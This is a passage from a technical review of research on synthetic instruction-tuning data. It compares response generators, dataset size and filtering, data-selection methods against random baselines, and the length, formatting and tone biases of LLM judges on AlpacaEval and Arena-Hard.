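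The twenty-generator study gives this idea mixed support. Xu and colleagues report that base models learned better from generators in their own family. For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, the best of the nineteen generators was the base model's own chat version, which beat a model more than 100 times larger. But Qwen2-1.5B learned very little from its own chat version, and the two Llama base models did worse with all five Llama generators than with any Gemma or Qwen2.5 generator. Those two also scored higher when trained on Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers than on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's, the reverse of the Magpie result. Meta did not make Llama-3-8B-Instruct from either of them, so the advantage may be strongest between a base model and its own chat version.

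Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage has little practical use, because a developer who has the chat version can use it directly. It matters more for ranking datasets, because most published comparisons use a Llama base model and Llama chat models generated Magpie's answers. Tests on Qwen base models might show a smaller lead for Magpie.

Sharing a model family with the generator also matters less than the generator's quality when generators differ greatly in quality. In Feuer and Hegde's tests, Llama-3.1-8B had a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 41.0% when fine-tuned on answers from Qwen2.5-72B and 24.9% when fine-tuned on answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the large model most closely related to it.

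### Predicting which generator will work

Fine-tuning a base model on every candidate generator's answers is expensive, so Xu and colleagues looked for a measure that could rank the generators in advance. A reward model can rate the answers, but its ratings mostly rose with generator size and so couldn't explain why some larger generators did worse. Xu and colleagues added the base model's loss on the answers, which is low when the base model already finds them probable. Loss alone isn't enough, since dull, simple answers can also be highly probable. They borrowed the idea of weighing return against risk from finance, with reward as the return and loss as the risk, and called the result the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR):

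CAR = r / (1 + β · L)

Here r is the average reward of a generator's answers, L is the base model's average loss on them, and β sets how heavily a poor fit counts. Xu and colleagues set β to 3. Suppose generator A has a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and generator B has a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.5. A's CAR is 10/4, or 2.50, and B's is 12/5.5, or 2.18. A ranks first because its answers fit the base model better, despite their lower reward.

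They then compared each measure's ranking of the nineteen generators with the ranking after fine-tuning. The table gives the Spearman correlation, averaged over the five base models.

| Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| CAR | 0.889 |
| Reward alone (best of three reward models) | 0.871 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 0.837 |
| Length of the answers | 0.590 |
| Perplexity of the answers | 0.432 |

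Perplexity is the exponential of the base model's average loss per token. Instruction-following difficulty is the perplexity of the answers when the model is given the instruction, divided by their perplexity when it is not.

CAR beats the plain reward by only 0.018. With nineteen generators, a measure would gain about that much by correcting the rank of one generator that was four or five places out. About 70% of the gain comes from one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, and on Llama-3.2-3B the plain reward did slightly better. Xu and colleagues also tried a weaker reward model and wrote that CAR still beat the reward alone, but their figures average 0.798 for CAR and 0.804 for the reward.

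A more basic problem is that CAR's ranking depends partly on an arbitrary zero point. A reward model of this kind learns only which of two answers is better, so subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which answer scores higher, but it can change the order of the CAR scores. In the example above, subtracting 8 from both rewards gives A a CAR of 2/4, or 0.50, and B a CAR of 4/5.5, or 0.73, which puts B first. The fit between generator and base model may well matter, but these results are weak evidence that CAR is the right way to measure it.

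*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) applies the idea to individual answers with a method called GRAPE. For each instruction, GRAPE takes answers from several models and keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. This requires one pass through the base model per answer and no training. GRAPE leaves the instructions unchanged, whereas earlier methods used perplexity to pick harder ones. The paper also reports that training on low-probability answers to the same instructions hurt performance.

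A model can assign high probability to a bad answer. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had a model rewrite correct answers to be as repetitive and redundant as possible. These answers had lower perplexity than GPT-4's, because perplexity mainly reflects fluency and familiar style. The risk is lower for GRAPE when all the candidates are serious attempts at an answer, but a developer who relied on probability alone could select padded answers.

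### AgoraBench

In most of the experiments so far, the model writes responses to instructions it is given. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) also tests how well models write new instructions and improve existing instruction-response pairs. Its benchmark, AgoraBench, compares six models on these three tasks in mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each model produces 10,000 examples per setting from the same prompt and starting data. Kim and colleagues then fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on the unfiltered examples for five passes.

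They report results as Performance Gap Recovered (PGR), which compares the fine-tuned model's improvement with that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version:

PGR = 100 × (fine-tuned model − base model) / (Meta's chat version − base model)

Each term is a benchmark score. Meta's chat version scores 24.2 on AlpacaEval. If the base model scored 2.0 (an illustrative figure), a fine-tuned model that scored 8.7 would have a PGR of 100 × (8.7 − 2.0)/(24.2 − 2.0), or about 30. A PGR of 100 means the 10,000 examples worked as well as Meta's whole training process. A negative PGR means the fine-tuned model did worse than the base model, which is given worked examples in its prompt.

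The table gives the PGR for instruction following, which Kim and colleagues measured with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Generator | New pairs | Answers to Magpie-Pro instructions | Improved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.1 | 30.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.0 | 13.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.1 | 12.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 7.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
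| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-4o leads in the first two columns and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the third. The middle column is the closest to Magpie's own swap because it keeps the instructions fixed. There, the three Llama generators are almost level despite a fiftyfold range in size, much as in the twenty-generator study. Belonging to the base model's family didn't help them either, even though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the base model's own chat version. GPT-4 came last in the twenty-generator study, but GPT-4o is a newer model, and part of the difference between the two results may come from the judges.

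Claude's scores show why it helps to test instruction writing separately from answering. Claude nearly matched GPT-4o when it wrote both instructions and answers, but recovered less than half as much of the gap as GPT-4o when it only answered Magpie's instructions. Its strength may be in writing instructions. When GPT-4o rated the instructions' difficulty from 1 to 5, Claude's averaged 3.5, the highest of the six. Hard instructions aren't enough on their own, though. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered only 6.2% of the gap, even though its instructions averaged 3.1, the same as GPT-4o's.

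Kim and colleagues found no strong relation between how well a model solves problems and how well it generates training data. The clearest example is coding, where new problems generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered 55.7% of the gap and Claude's recovered 23.4%, even though Claude is much better at coding. In instruction following, however, the three models with the highest AlpacaEval scores were also the three best generators in every column.

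Kim and colleagues then tried to predict PGR from measured properties of the data, such as the quality, difficulty and variety of the examples. Five combinations of these properties explained only 32.5% of the variation in PGR, so the measures miss most of what makes a good generator. The paper says the five combinations explain 93.4% of the variation in PGR, but that figure comes from a principal component analysis and is the share of variation in the measured properties themselves.

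The rankings also compare generators only at equal numbers of examples. GPT-4o mini costs about a seventeenth as much as GPT-4o, and training on 50,000 new pairs from it improved instruction following more than training on 10,000 from GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost. Kim and colleagues used only one base model, so AgoraBench can't show whether the generators would rank differently with a Qwen or Gemma model.

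### Better answers or preference training

The choice of response generator also affects what preference optimization seems to add. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude answer about 46,000 single-turn ShareGPT requests that GPT-3.5 had originally answered. They fine-tuned several base models on each set of answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the requests and then applied DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 or Claude choosing the better of two answers.

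Adding DPO after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than ten points for most base models. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or better without any preference training. For Mistral-7B, DPO added about 14 points, while switching to GPT-4's answers added roughly 20. When Sharma and colleagues applied DPO with GPT-4's preferences after SFT on GPT-4's answers, it added little or nothing. They conclude that much of DPO's apparent benefit came from making up for a weak response generator. Results were similar when Claude supplied both the answers and the preferences.

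The size of these gains is less certain. Sharma and colleagues used the first version of AlpacaEval, which has no length correction, and the judge was the same model that wrote the stronger answers. This could favour SFT on those answers. But that model also chose the preferences for DPO, so DPO was trained on the judge's own preferences.

Their finding suggests another explanation for the Magpie paper's results, in which DPO more than doubled UltraChat's LC but Magpie-Pro still scored higher without DPO. ChatGPT wrote UltraChat's answers, whereas the preferences in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The weakness of UltraChat's original answers may explain much of both the gain from DPO and Magpie's lead. An experimenter could test this by having Llama-3-70B-Instruct answer UltraChat's requests, fine-tuning the base model on the result, and then adding DPO.

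## Experiments that vary size and filtering

Released datasets differ in size, in what their makers filtered out, and in who wrote the answers. Size explains little of Magpie's lead over older datasets. The effect of filtering is harder to judge, because few dataset papers compare a filtered set with a random sample of the same size.

### Examples, tokens and updates

A fixed recipe doesn't give every dataset the same amount of training. Xu and colleagues made two passes over each dataset, which without packing comes to 7,000 updates for ShareGPT and about 404,000 for GenQA. With packing, Evol-Instruct got only about 520 updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 100, almost a fifth of the run.

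Experimenters can equalise the amount of training across datasets in three ways. The simplest is to take the same number of examples from each. This shows which dataset improves the model more per example, which matters to a developer who pays for each example, for instance to have a person check it. But the amount of text can still differ greatly. By the token counts in the Magpie paper, 100,000 WildChat conversations contain about 131 million tokens, while 100,000 Magpie-Air pairs contain about 43 million.

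Matching by response tokens gives each model the same amount of text to learn from. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of tokens, so this comparison shows which dataset produces the better model for a given computing budget. Chen and colleagues matched GenQA to WizardLM by tokens. However, a dataset with long responses contributes fewer requests under this method. To match 100,000 Magpie-Air pairs in total tokens, WildChat would supply only about 33,000 conversations.

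Matching by updates fixes the length of the training run, so the model goes through a small dataset more times than a large one. This comparison shows which release works best for a developer with a fixed training schedule. In 7,000 updates of 32 conversations each, a model would go through all of ShareGPT twice but train on only 3.5% of GenQA. With packing, each update covers a roughly fixed number of tokens, so matching by updates becomes almost the same as matching by tokens.

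### Larger samples from one dataset

Comparing samples of different sizes from one dataset keeps the method and the response generator fixed. Xu and colleagues did this with unfiltered Magpie-Air and got a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 20.17% with 100,000 pairs, 21.99% with 300,000 and 22.96% with three million. The table also includes similar tests by Zhu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues.

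| Dataset | Base model | Sizes compared | Change in LC | Change in WR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air, raw | Llama-3-8B | 100K to 3M | +2.8 | −0.2 |
| Magpie-Pro, raw | Llama-3-8B | 300K to 1M | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| SynthQuestions | Qwen2.5-7B | 100K to 400K | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| PiKa | Llama-3-8B | 10K to 30K | +1.8 | +0.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the quantity of data plays a critical role. The length-controlled (LC) win rate rose in every test, but the gains are small for such large increases in data. Training on thirty times as much Magpie-Air data did not change the plain win rate and raised the Arena-Hard score only from 15.7% to 16.1%. The sampling error on each win rate is about 1.2 points. Yin and colleagues trained on three random samples of 10,000 PiKa pairs, and the LC win rate varied by 0.9 points between them, which is half the gain from tripling the data.

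The Magpie samples may also differ in how varied their instructions are. Xu and colleagues used the first 100,000 or 300,000 pairs of each dataset. They had generated both datasets in batches. The first batch they list for each has 300,000 instructions generated at a temperature of 1.0, and later batches use temperatures up to 1.25. If the files follow that order, the smaller samples contain only the less varied instructions from the first batch, and part of the gain from a larger sample would come from variety.

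Magpie's lead in the main comparison can't be an effect of dataset size. The 100,000-pair sample of Magpie-Air is no larger than any of the nine other datasets, and it has about a twentieth as many tokens as WildChat. The model trained on this sample still has an LC of 20.2%, compared with 14.6% for WildChat, the best of the others.

Filtered Magpie-Pro seems to benefit more from size. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.5% with 100,000 pairs to 22.1% with 200,000 and 25.1% with 300,000. On Arena-Hard, the same three sets scored 17.2%, 15.9% and 18.9%, so the middle one did worst. The sets may also differ in response length. The filter's last step keeps the longest responses, so if Xu and colleagues made the smaller sets the same way, those sets contain only the very longest.

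### Equal numbers of examples

Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on 100,000 random examples from each of four datasets. SynthQuestions and OpenHermes 2.5 had nearly the same LC scores. The first column of figures below, calculated from the paper's average lengths, shows how much text each sample contained.

| 100K examples from | Tokens | 7B model, LC | 7B model, WR | 14B model, LC | 14B model, WR |
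|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthQuestions | 80M | 17.3 | 16.0 | 24.3 | 22.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35M | 16.1 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 13.2 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 33M | 11.4 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| GenQA | 28M | 11.3 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 6.3 |

The models trained on SynthQuestions had more than twice as much training text as the others. Their lead over OpenHermes 2.5 on the plain win rate is 6 points with the smaller base model and 9 with the larger, but length control removes nearly all of it, so longer answers probably explain most of the lead. Longer answers are less likely to explain the results on MATH, a set of competition problems with fixed answers, where the smaller model scored 41.2% after training on SynthQuestions and 29.8% after OpenHermes 2.5. Zhu and colleagues had added mathematics and code documents to their source material.

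PiKa is the most striking case of a small dataset beating large ones. It has 30,000 pairs to Magpie-Pro's 300,000, but Magpie-Pro has only about three and a half times as many tokens. PiKa's responses average about 1,300 tokens, and the whole dataset has roughly 42 million, while 300,000 Magpie-Pro pairs of average length have about 143 million.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Yin and colleagues tested whether a better choice of 30,000 Magpie-Pro pairs would match PiKa. They picked the pairs that scored highest on the reward model they had used for PiKa. The resulting model had an LC of 20.9%, compared with 32.8% for PiKa. Selection by reward therefore doesn't account for PiKa's lead, though PiKa's responses were still longer and came from a different generator.

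Yin and colleagues attribute PiKa's performance to the difficulty of its instructions. GPT-4o rated their difficulty 7.4 out of 10 on average, against 2.7 for Magpie-Pro. To test this explanation, they had a language model rewrite PiKa's instructions into easier versions and generated new responses. The table shows the results for 10,000 pairs. The average for Magpie-Pro appears to come from a sample of the same size.

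| Instructions | Response generator | Difficulty | LC | WR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa | GPT-4o | 7.4 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| PiKa, made easier | GPT-4o | 3.6 | 24.4 | 17.8 |
| PiKa, made easier again | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 21.9 | 15.0 |
| PiKa | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 7.4 | 14.6 | 16.3 |
| Magpie-Pro | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2.7 | 15.4 | 16.9 |

When GPT-4o wrote the responses, harder instructions clearly went with higher scores. Length control raises the scores for the easier versions well above their plain win rates, which suggests that easier instructions also led to shorter answers. The shorter answers probably explain some of the drop in the plain win rate, but a gap of nine points remains in the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

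The last two rows are stronger evidence against the explanation. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered both sets of instructions, PiKa did slightly worse than Magpie-Pro despite being much harder. Yin and colleagues reply that a weaker model can't answer expert questions well, and GPT-4o did rate Llama's responses to PiKa lower, at 7.0 instead of 9.6. Hard instructions may help only when the model answering them can answer them well. Either way, PiKa's success with 30,000 pairs depends as much on GPT-4o's answers as on the instructions.

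### How Magpie's filters work

Xu and colleagues tried six filters on the million pairs in Magpie-Pro. The one behind their headline result has four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rates each instruction from "very poor" to "excellent", and the filter drops those below "average".
2. An embedding model turns each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The filter drops instructions that have the same embedding as another.
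3. A reward model scores each response, and the filter drops those that score −12 or less. This mainly removes refusals and responses that repeat themselves.
4. The filter keeps the 300,000 longest of the remaining responses.

The other filters change some of these rules. Filter 2 requires instructions rated at least "good" and at least "easy". Filter 5 has the same rules but no length cut, and it leaves 338,000 pairs. Filter 6 takes half its instructions from those rated "easy" and half from harder ones, and keeps the 200,000 longest responses. Instead of using the reward threshold, Filter 4 requires the response to score higher than the base model's attempt at the same instruction.

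| Magpie-Pro data | Pairs | LC | WR | WR minus LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, first 300K | 300K | 21.65 | 22.19 | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| Unfiltered, all | 1M | 24.16 | 23.93 | −0.2 | 16.7 |
| Filter 5 (no length cut) | 338K | 24.85 | 25.12 | 0.3 | 18.4 |
| Filter 2 | 300K | 25.15 | 26.50 | 1.4 | 18.9 |
| Headline filter | 300K | 25.08 | 29.47 | 4.4 | 18.9 |
| Filter 6 | 200K | 23.20 | 28.43 | 5.2 | 17.9 |

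Comparing Filters 2 and 5 gives the cleanest test of length, because the only difference is that Filter 2 drops the 38,000 pairs with the shortest responses. Dropping them raised AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points, its plain win rate by 1.4 and the Arena-Hard score by 0.5. These gains are small enough to be chance, but the cut removed only 11% of the pairs, so length could still have an effect.

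The headline filter accepts more instructions than Filter 2, then selects the same number of responses by taking the longest from this larger pool. Its responses must therefore be at least as long on average. Its plain AlpacaEval win rate is three points higher than Filter 2's, but its length-controlled (LC) win rate and Arena-Hard score are nearly the same, which is consistent with the extra wins coming from longer answers. Filter 6, which keeps the fewest responses, also has a large gap between its plain and LC win rates.

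Filter 3 doesn't fit the pattern. Xu and colleagues list no quality or difficulty rule for it, so its responses should be even longer, yet its plain win rate is only 1.3 points above its length-controlled win rate. Length is probably one reason for the headline filter's high plain win rate, but there may be others.

Filter 5 scores 3.2 LC points higher than the first 300,000 unfiltered pairs. Length cuts can't explain the difference, since Filter 5 has none. Its other rules may have helped, but its pairs also came from the whole million, including the batches generated at higher temperatures. Training on the whole million without any filter gave an LC of 24.2%, only 0.7 points below Filter 5. There is no comparison with a random 338,000 pairs from the full million, so much of the apparent effect of filtering could come from drawing on a more varied pool. Filter 5's 1.7-point gain over the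 unfiltered million on Arena-Hard is better evidence that the filter helps.

Filtering made little difference for Magpie-Air. The filter selected good instructions of at least medium difficulty and again kept the longest responses. Compared with training on the first 300,000 pairs, training on the filtered data raised the plain win rate by 2.3 points and the LC by 0.7, but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 0.9. Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter is best on every benchmark.

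### Chosen subsets against random ones

The idea that a few good examples are enough goes back to LIMA, the 2023 set of 1,000 carefully selected pairs. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2024) cites it as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. People preferred models trained on such a set to models trained on noisier datasets ten times larger. But better results than a larger dataset from another source don't show that careful selection was the reason. Testing that requires comparing the selected set with a random sample of the same size from the same pool.

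Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, ran this test on six methods that don't need a stronger outside model. They selected 10,000 examples at a time from OpenHermes 2.5 and from the English part of WildChat, and trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B for three passes. The methods were:

- LESS, which picks examples whose effect on the model's parameters resembles that of a target set.
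- IFD, or instruction-following difficulty, which compares how probable an answer is with and without its instruction.
- SelectIT, which has language models rate each example and takes account of how certain they are.
- Cross-entropy, which picks the examples with the highest loss.
- DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds examples unlike those already chosen.
- ZIP, which picks examples that contain little repetition, measured by how well a compression program shrinks them.

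Xia and colleagues also drew five random samples from each dataset. They averaged scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and following constraints in instructions, all of which a program can mark. Testing six methods on two datasets and two base models gave 24 results. Five were better than the best random sample, ten were worse than the worst, and nine fell in between. No method beat all the random samples in more than two of its four trials.

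They also report that none of the methods was significantly better than random selection, with p-values of 0.30 or more. This test is weak because it pools scores that range from about 30 to over 80 across different tasks, so even a useful improvement would be hard to detect. The spread of the random samples is better evidence. With Llama-3-8B and OpenHermes 2.5, their averages ranged from 51.6 to 54.0, so a selection method that beats a single random sample could easily have done so by chance.

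Some methods seem to fail because they choose examples that are too alike. Xia and colleagues grouped the OpenHermes examples into clusters and applied the methods within each cluster. This raised the cross-entropy method's average from 47.6 to 52.5 on Llama-3-8B and from 54.0 to 57.2 on Qwen2-7B. Both results moved into the range of the random samples but not above it, and random sampling keeps the variety of the pool without extra computation.

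Xia and colleagues then tried selecting by length within clusters. On Llama-3-8B this beat all five random samples from each dataset, averaging 56.2 for OpenHermes and 55.5 for WildChat, about three and two points above the random mean. On Qwen2-7B it matched random selection for OpenHermes and did slightly worse for WildChat. No language-model judge was involved, so a judge's bias toward length can't explain the gain on Llama. But 10,000 long examples contain more tokens than 10,000 random ones, so the gain may come from the extra text. They didn't include a random sample with the same number of tokens.

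Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested data selection at the sizes developers use. Their main pool held 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tulu V2 Mix before they were reduced. They selected 326,000 examples, the size of the published mixture, and trained Llama-2-7B on them for two passes. Their random samples either followed the proportions of the pool or, in what they call balanced sampling, drew as equally as possible from each source.

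Their best method, RDS+, starts with a small set of target examples, which are requests and answers for the tasks the model should do well on. It runs these and every example in the pool through the base model, and averages the model's internal activations to turn each text into a list of numbers. For each task, RDS+ scores every example in the pool by its highest similarity to any of that task's target examples. It then cycles through the tasks, adding the highest-scoring remaining example for each, until the dataset is large enough. The table includes the average score over seven tests and the individual scores for two of them. SQuAD is a reading test with short answers.

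| How the 326K examples were chosen | Average | AlpacaEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, pool proportions | 44.5 | 33.9 | 81.5 |
| Random, balanced | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 |
| Highest loss | 36.6 | 5.6 | 80.3 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 |
| Similarity, using GTR (a separate embedding model) | 48.0 | 35.7 | 88.4 |
| RDS+, with examples of the test tasks | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 |
| RDS+, with Arena-Hard requests | 50.4 | 59.4 | 81.3 |
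| Tulu V2 Mix, chosen by people | 49.5 | 54.4 | 86.9 |

Among the automatic methods, only RDS+ and GTR beat the balanced random sample on average, GTR by half a point. RDS+ has an advantage over random selection because it uses examples of the test tasks, but it did almost as well with Arena-Hard requests as its targets. The two random samples differ by three points on average and by nine on AlpacaEval, so "better than random" means little unless a paper explains how it drew the random sample. The AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable with the LC scores for Magpie. They probably come from the benchmark's first version, since Ivison and colleagues largely followed Wang and colleagues' procedure.

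Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+ did as well as training on the entire pool, with average scores of 50.9 and 50.8. With about a million selected examples, it did better. A well-chosen subset can therefore match or beat the full dataset, which makes comparisons of whole datasets hard to interpret.

Selecting examples also takes computation, though. Ivison and colleagues estimate that reading a token takes a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring the whole pool once takes about as much as two training passes over 970,000 examples of average length. When they included that computation, they found that RDS+ was worth using only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. For a 10,000-example dataset, a developer would do better to use the same computation to train on a larger random sample.

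A second experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples from the sources of Tulu 3, a later mixture. With 939,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 76.1, the balanced random sample 74.7 and the official mixture 73.3. Human selection did worse than random selection here, though it had done better for the older mixture. Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for each random sample but ran the other methods only once, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

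### When the filter and the judge favour the same answers

Many filters use a reward model, often trained on the same kind of comparisons between answers that a judge makes. If the reward model and the judge both favor confident wording or neat headings, the filter will select answers with those features and the fine-tuned model will learn to produce them. This raises its score relative to a model trained on a random subset, even if its answers are no more accurate or useful.

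For example, a reward model might add up points for accuracy and presentation. If one answer gets 7 for accuracy and 1 for presentation, and another gets 6 and 3, the filter keeps the second, by 9 points to 8. A judge that weighs the two qualities the same way would also score the second answer higher, but a reader who checks only the facts would have kept the first. Over thousands of instructions, such choices can give a dataset a style that the judge scores highly.

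The strength of the bias depends on how much the filter relies on reward scores. Magpie-Pro's headline filter drops only very low-scoring responses, so the reward model has little influence on the style of the rest. PiKa keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate responses to each instruction. In the twenty-generator study, training on a reward model's highest-scoring answers instead of its lowest-scoring ones raised the LC win rate by 2.9 points. That gain could reflect better answers, a style the judge scores higher, or both.

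Yin and colleagues checked whether their reward model was just choosing long responses. Across 5,000 instructions with five candidates each, the chosen responses averaged 7.5% more characters than the rejected ones. The reward model picked the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, versus 20% by chance. They reasonably conclude that length wasn't the main factor, though the model did favor longer responses. Using a different reward model lowered the length-controlled win rate only from 31.0% to 29.9%. The result is therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one reward model, but it could still come from preferences that both reward models share with the judge.

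On six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics that don't use a judge, the PiKa model averaged 63.5, the same as the ShareGPT model and 0.4 points above the Magpie-Pro model. PiKa's large lead on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore isn't a sign of greater knowledge. It could still reflect a real improvement in how clearly or fully the model answers, which these mostly multiple-choice tests wouldn't detect.

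A filter can also select requests that resemble the benchmark's. Zhu and colleagues scored their instructions on criteria adapted from those used to build Arena-Hard and kept the highest-scoring ones in each topic. They also filtered a pool of human requests, keeping the 29,000 that met all seven criteria. Llama-3-8B scored 16.8% on AlpacaEval when trained on these, compared with 14.6% when trained on the much larger WildChat. The researchers didn't report results for a random 29,000 requests from the same pool, so the criteria's contribution is unknown.

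Ivison and colleagues' results show that such selection can raise the AlpacaEval score while lowering scores on other tests, a loss that AlpacaEval alone would not reveal. When they used Arena-Hard requests to choose 939,000 examples from the Tulu 3 sources, the AlpacaEval score was 84.5, twelve points above the balanced random sample. But the average over all seven tests fell from 74.7 to 67.3, with drops of 19 points on questions in eleven languages and 21 on SQuAD. With the older pool, IFD selection scored 14 points higher than the balanced random sample on AlpacaEval but 71 points lower on SQuAD.

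## Tests of the judges themselves

A judge may prefer an answer for its content or for features such as length and formatting. To separate the two, researchers have changed one feature of the answers and had the judge score them again, or compared the judge's scores with results on tests of knowledge and safety. They have also had a different judge score the same answers.

### Length

The length-controlled win rate (LC) removes much more of the length effect for some models than for others. Dubois and colleagues prompted six models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The table gives each model's lowest and highest scores across the three prompts, with the difference in brackets.

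| Model | WR | LC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 (41.4) | 41.9 to 51.6 (9.7) |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7 to 24.6 (10.9) | 23.0 to 23.7 (0.7) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 (15.2) | 18.2 to 30.3 (12.1) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 (13.8) | 21.6 to 33.8 (12.2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 (5.4) | 15.8 to 22.0 (6.2) |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 to 2.9 (0.9) | 4.5 to 6.8 (2.3) |

Length control cuts GPT-4 Turbo's range by three quarters and nearly eliminates Mixtral's. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca-7B, the range in points grows, because the correction raises their scores and widens the differences along with them. Most models in dataset comparisons score closer to these two than to GPT-4 Turbo. A one-sentence prompt changed Alpaca-7B's length-controlled score by 2.3 points, as much as the gap between many rival datasets.

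*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. In its controlled experiments, length affected the judges' verdicts through information mass, so a correction that removes the whole effect of length would also remove credit for useful detail.

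Newer judges may be less sensitive to length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers that people had also judged. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, because the longer answer is often better and a good judge should choose it somewhat more often. The test used existing answers, so it doesn't show how these judges respond to answers padded on purpose.

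### Formatting and tone

Li and colleagues tried their style instructions on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on Llama. Telling the models to avoid markdown lowered Gemini's Arena-Hard score from 78.6 to 61.7 and GPT-3.5's from 23.1 to 18.0. Telling them to use as much markdown as possible lowered both scores slightly, to 74.5 and 22.0. The judge seems to give the highest scores to answers with the amount of formatting that chat models normally use.

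Answers without markdown were also shorter, so formatting alone doesn't explain the loss. With style control, GPT-3.5's markdown-free version scores within three points of its ordinary version, but Gemini's is still 13 points behind. Either the instruction made Gemini's answers worse, or the four style measurements miss something that affects the judge's scores. That could be tone, which style control doesn't measure. An instruction to be chatty lowered Gemini's score by ten points and GPT-3.5's by six, but barely changed Llama's.

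Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the effects of style and factual errors on scores. They took the Arena-Hard answers of a Llama-3-8B model trained on Magpie and then with DPO, and made four altered versions. For one, they changed an important fact in each answer by hand, for instance from "always" to "never". For the other three, they told GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers but leave the factual claims alone. The table shows how much of the original score each version lost.

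| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized an unpleasant tone about seven times as heavily as a factual error. However, the sarcastic rewrite changed every sentence, while the error changed only one fact. There was no human panel for comparison, and people might also reject an obnoxious answer outright. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge for this test to save money, and it is poor at spotting errors. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini chose the correct answer only 68% of the time on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

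Researchers have also shown that answers with no relevant content can win on benchmarks of this kind.

In a second experiment, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues asked judges to score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict. They averaged the scores for each model and correlated each criterion with the overall score. Across four judges, the mean correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. The correlation for conciseness was low even though Arena-Hard's standard instructions tell the judge to value it.

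The correlation for style doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts. A capable model tends to write well and get its facts right, and a judge that has picked a winner may give it high marks for everything. The edited answers are better evidence because each edit changes only one thing.

### Judged scores and tests with fixed answers

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues also combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items with known answers. They used it to compare Llama-3-8B models trained on three instruction datasets, before and after DPO.

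| Training data | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu mixture, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

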